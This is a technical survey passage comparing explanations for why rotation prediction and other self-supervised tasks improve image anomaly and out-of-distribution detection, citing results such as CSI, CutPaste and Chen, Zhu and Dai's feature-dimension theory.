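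In *Rotation Has Two Sides*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a rotation classifier on each CIFAR-10 class and measured its rotation accuracy and its one-class detection AUROC every five passes through the data. Within each class the two rose together, with a correlation above 0.9. The correlation was also above 0.9 across the ten finished models.

The correlation during training is weak evidence, because any two measures that improve with training will be correlated. The comparison between classes is more informative, although it has only ten data points. The classes may differ because some have more images with no clear orientation. According to hand labels for the CIFAR-10 training images, 18.5% of the cats have no clear orientation, but only 0.9% of the cars. On a ResNet-18, rotation prediction averages an AUROC of about 93% on the four classes with the fewest such images (cars,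 horses, ships and trucks) and about 84% on the four with the most (cats, birds, planes and frogs).

A photo of a plane taken from below may look natural at any angle. The network then predicts the photo's rotation wrongly, as it would for an anomaly, and the detector wrongly flags the photo as anomalous. Wang and colleagues conclude that rotation errors alone can't reliably separate such images from anomalies.

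A similar correlation exists in classifiers trained on labelled data. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained one network to name objects and predict rotations. They tested it on 500 versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, altered with effects such as noise, blur and changed colours. Accuracy on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.977 across these sets. On altered photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the correlation was 0.883. They suggest that both tasks use the same features, so an alteration that makes the features less suitable lowers accuracy on both.

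This supports the idea that rotation errors show when a network's features are failing, but it has several limits as evidence about anomaly detection:

- All the objects belonged to familiar classes, and the accuracies are averages over whole test sets. They don't show whether a single rotation error identifies a single strange image.
- The random alterations sometimes included rotating the image, which interferes with rotation prediction directly and may inflate the correlation.
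- The relationship doesn't hold between networks. A ResNet-44 named 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and a VGG11 only 92.5%, but the VGG11 was better at predicting rotations, at 91.3% against 88.8%.

The result also points to a weakness in a detector that scores rotation errors. If blur or noise causes those errors, the detector will tend to flag a blurred photograph of a familiar object. Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should ignore such changes.

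Deng and colleagues used the correlation to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes, their estimate was 91.9% and the true accuracy was 88.2%. Counting the images on which the classifier was more than 90% confident gave a closer estimate, 86.9%, although that method depends heavily on the threshold. Rotation errors are therefore not obviously a better warning sign than the classifier's own confidence.

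The strongest evidence against task failure as a complete explanation is that Sohn and colleagues got better results from the same rotation network by scoring its features with a kernel density estimate (KDE) instead of using its rotation errors. Mean AUROC over five one-class tests, weighted by the number of classes, rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, and AUROC on Fashion-MNIST rose from 87.4% to 94.6%. The features therefore contained information about anomalies that the rotation errors did not capture.

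Heat maps of the pixels that most affected each score show that, on photographs of cats and dogs, the rotation classifier sometimes relied on irrelevant details, such as a human face in the background. For KDE on contrastive features, the heat maps highlighted parts such as the dog's face.

### Altered images as stand-in outliers

Rotated images may substitute for the real outliers used in outlier exposure, without anyone having to collect outliers. If so, a rotation classifier's probability that an image is upright can serve as a normality score by itself.

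If this explanation is right, an altered image should help only if it looks abnormal. Wang and colleagues tested this by finding the rotated images that still look normal. They first trained a SimCLR network without rotations. They then trained a small extra layer to choose, from a pool of rotated images, a set whose features match those of the original training images as closely as possible. They counted a rotated copy as normal if this layer rated it at least as likely to be normal as the upright original.

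They then changed CSI so that it treats such copies as the same image and doesn't predict their rotation. With planes as the normal class, AUROC rose from 73.1% to 84.2% on the planes without a clear orientation, but only from 93.2% to 93.4% on the other planes. The average on one-class CIFAR-10 rose from 94.3% to 94.8%. These results fit the stand-in explanation well but don't prove it, because the change also removed impossible cases from the rotation task, which should help under most of the other explanations too.

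The stand-in explanation also predicts that altered images work better when they resemble the real anomalies, as the study of 420 tasks found. Similarly, in industrial inspection, Li and colleagues trained a network to detect thin coloured strips, which look a little like scratches, and it reached 85.0% on MVTec, compared with 73.1% for rotation. Using strips cut from the same image instead raised this to 93.5%.

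Two results are harder to explain this way. Sohn and colleagues' detector also improved when they treated mirrored copies as different images, although a mirrored horse looks normal. Hendrycks and colleagues got much better one-class results from combining real outliers with the rotation and shift tasks than from outliers alone, although real outliers should make the stand-ins unnecessary.

### Features that a classifier would discard

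Ahmed and Courville, Moon and colleagues, and Winkens and colleagues all argue that a classifier can ignore whatever it doesn't need to separate its classes, and that an auxiliary task can make it keep more information about the image.

Chen, Zhu and Dai (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Self-Supervised Learning in Out-of-Distribution Detection Task*, turned this idea into a theory. They argue that a good detector needs a large feature space in which the familiar images occupy only a small part. They measure size by the number of independent directions in which the features vary.

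Their theory covers a network whose last hidden layer is linear. The earlier layers compute a list of numbers z, a matrix $W_f$ turns it into the features $f=W_f z$, and a matrix W, with one column per class, turns the features into logits. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights with strength δ. When training has converged, the penalty and the classification loss balance, which gives

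$$W_f=-\frac{1}{\delta}\;\text{average}\big[\,W\,(p-y)\,z^{\top}\big]$$

Here p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The average is over the training images. Every column of $W_f$ is therefore a linear combination of the columns of W, and so are the features of any input, familiar or not. With ten classes, the features can vary in at most nine directions, because the probabilities sum to one and this makes the ten columns of W sum to zero. A rotation head adds four more columns and, by the same argument, at most three more directions.

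In networks with the extra linear layer, the measurements match the predicted limits exactly. On CIFAR-10, the features of familiar and OOD images together varied in nine directions without the rotation head and in 12 with it. In ordinary networks, which lack that layer, the limit was less sharp, but the variation still dropped steeply near the tenth direction without rotation prediction and near the thirteenth with it. The drop was steeper in wider networks.

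Rotation training also made the features of each familiar class more compact. Chen, Zhu and Dai think the early layers reserve space for the unusual local patterns in rotated images, which leaves less space for upright images. They expect this effect only in a fairly large network and with transformations that change local patterns.

They trained four versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier to separate the two effects. One predicted shifts of a single pixel, which hardly change the local patterns. Another processed rotated images during training but had no rotation loss, so the rotated images could affect it only through batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values using averages over the images that pass through. The score was always the MSP of the class output. The AUROCs are averages over eight OOD sets.

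| Training | More directions overall | More compact classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | No | No | 90.7% |
| Predicting one-pixel shifts | Yes | No | 91.8% |
| Rotated images without a rotation loss | No | Yes | 94.9% |
| Predicting rotations | Yes | Yes | 96.5% |

About 70% of the gain from rotation training appeared in a network that never had to predict a rotation. This result is hard to reconcile with explanations based on shape or on failing the task, at least for labelled classifiers. The evidence would be more convincing with a control that passed other unusual images through the network, because changing the averages in batch normalization may affect the classifier's confidence for reasons unrelated to rotation.

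The last row also helps separate the effects of training and scoring, which Hendrycks and colleagues changed together in their labelled experiment. Chen, Zhu and Dai used the same type of network and eight OOD sets, and got 96.5% without the rotation error in the score, while Hendrycks and colleagues got 96.2% with it. The training therefore seems to account for nearly all of the average gain, though the rotation error may still help on some sets, such as house numbers, and hurt on others.

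The theory proves how many directions the features can use, but proves nothing about AUROC. MSP also can't detect movement in a direction that has no effect on the class logits, so the extra directions can help it only indirectly. Suppose the features have two dimensions. The weights for two classes are vectors of length 1 that point left and right, and the rotation weights point up and down. An OOD image whose feature vector has length 5 and points right gets logits of 5 and −5, for a confidence of 99.995%. If the vector keeps its length but points 80 degrees above horizontal, the logits are 0.87 and −0.87 and the confidence falls to 85%. A score based on distances would detect the upward movement directly.

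The relative gain in directions should also shrink as the number of classes grows, because rotation prediction adds three directions to the existing nine on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet-1K. The results of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark only partly fit this pattern. On near images, the gain over MSP was largest for CIFAR-10, as expected. On far images, it was larger for CIFAR-100 (10.6 points) than for CIFAR-10 (5.9 points). Their score included the rotation error, which may explain the large gain on far images.

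Ahmed and Courville expected the benefit to come from features that both tasks share, and they warned that splitting the features between the tasks would reduce the benefit. The count of exactly 12 directions suggests that the tasks use separate features, at least in the last layer. The tasks still share the earlier layers, so both accounts may be partly right.

Extra directions help only if familiar data stay compact in them. Familiar data did not stay compact in Mai and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, and contrastive training on a single class has a related problem because it spreads the outputs almost evenly. When Sohn and colleagues used the outputs of the extra network that SimCLR trains to detect anomalies, the results were only slightly better than guessing. Adding rotated copies made the outputs less evenly spread and detection much better.

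### Averaging over copies of the test image

Many of these detectors score dozens of copies of each test image. Combining several weak scores can produce a much stronger one, even if the network stays the same.

The network in the earlier example predicts the rotation correctly for 94.0% of normal images and 51.6% of anomalies. With one copy of each image, the AUROC is 71.2%. Counting the correct answers on four copies raises it to 92.1% if the answers are independent. In practice they are not, because all the copies show the same picture, so the true benefit is smaller.

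Averaging scores over 40 altered copies of each test image appears to improve CSI's result by about two points. With only four copies, CSI does about as well as a similar detector that Sohn and colleagues tested without averaging. Adding mirrored copies in training brought that detector within a point of the full CSI, still without averaging. Combining several trained networks has a similar but smaller effect on defect detection, where averaging the scores of five CutPaste models gave 96.1%, compared with 95.2% for one.

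Averaging can't explain the results for labelled classifiers. LoRot and the classifiers of Chen, Zhu and Dai score a single upright copy of each image and still gain several points from the auxiliary task.

### Which explanations compete

The task-failure and retained-features explanations conflict most, because they imply opposite effects of more general features. A detector that scores rotation errors needs a network that can predict the rotation of normal images but not of anomalies, and more general features let the network solve the task for both. If the detector instead measures distances between features, more general features should help. Reiss and colleagues found that the rotation detector got worse with pretrained networks, while nearest neighbours on the pretrained features beat it. Task failure therefore seems to be the right explanation for scores based on rotation errors, and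 retained features for scores based on feature distances.

The retained-features and stand-in-outlier explanations imply different requirements for a good transformation. If altered images serve as stand-ins for outliers, they have to look abnormal, preferably in the same way as the real anomalies. If the task helps by retaining features, it only has to require information that the network would otherwise ignore. The mirrored copies support the retained-features explanation, while the results on industrial defects support the stand-in explanation. But the same task can help in both ways. To find a pasted patch, a network has to learn how the normal surface continues from one place to the next, and it needs the same knowledge to find a scratch.

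The shape explanation is best understood as a special case of the retained-features explanation, since shape is one kind of information that a classifier can neglect. It is too narrow to cover contrastive learning or tabular data. The averaging explanation is compatible with all the others, because averaging improves the anomaly score without affecting how the network learned its features.

The table lists the explanations that best fit each of the main systems.

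| System | What the network predicts or contrasts | What the detector scores | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-transformation classifier | Which flip, shift and rotation | Transformation probabilities on 72 copies | Task failure, averaging |
| Rotation and shift heads, one class | Rotation and two shifts | Correct-answer probabilities on 36 copies | Task failure, averaging |
| Rotation head on a labelled classifier | Class and rotation | Class confidence and rotation error | Retained features, including shape; task failure on some far images |
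| LoRot | Class and rotation of a patch | Class confidence on one copy | Retained features |
| GOAD | Which transformation or random map | Distance to each transformation's centre | Task failure, averaging |
| NeuTraL AD | Learned copies against one another and the original | The training loss | Task failure |
| CSI | Different images and rotated copies; also rotation | Similarity, feature length and rotation logit, averaged over copies | Retained features, stand-in outliers, averaging |
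| SSD | Different images | Mahalanobis distance | Retained features |
| Rotation features with KDE | Rotation | Density of the features | Retained features |
| DeepSAD with altered copies | Normal images against altered copies | Distance from the centre | Stand-in outliers |
| CutPaste | Whether the image contains a pasted patch | Mahalanobis distance | Stand-in outliers, retained features |
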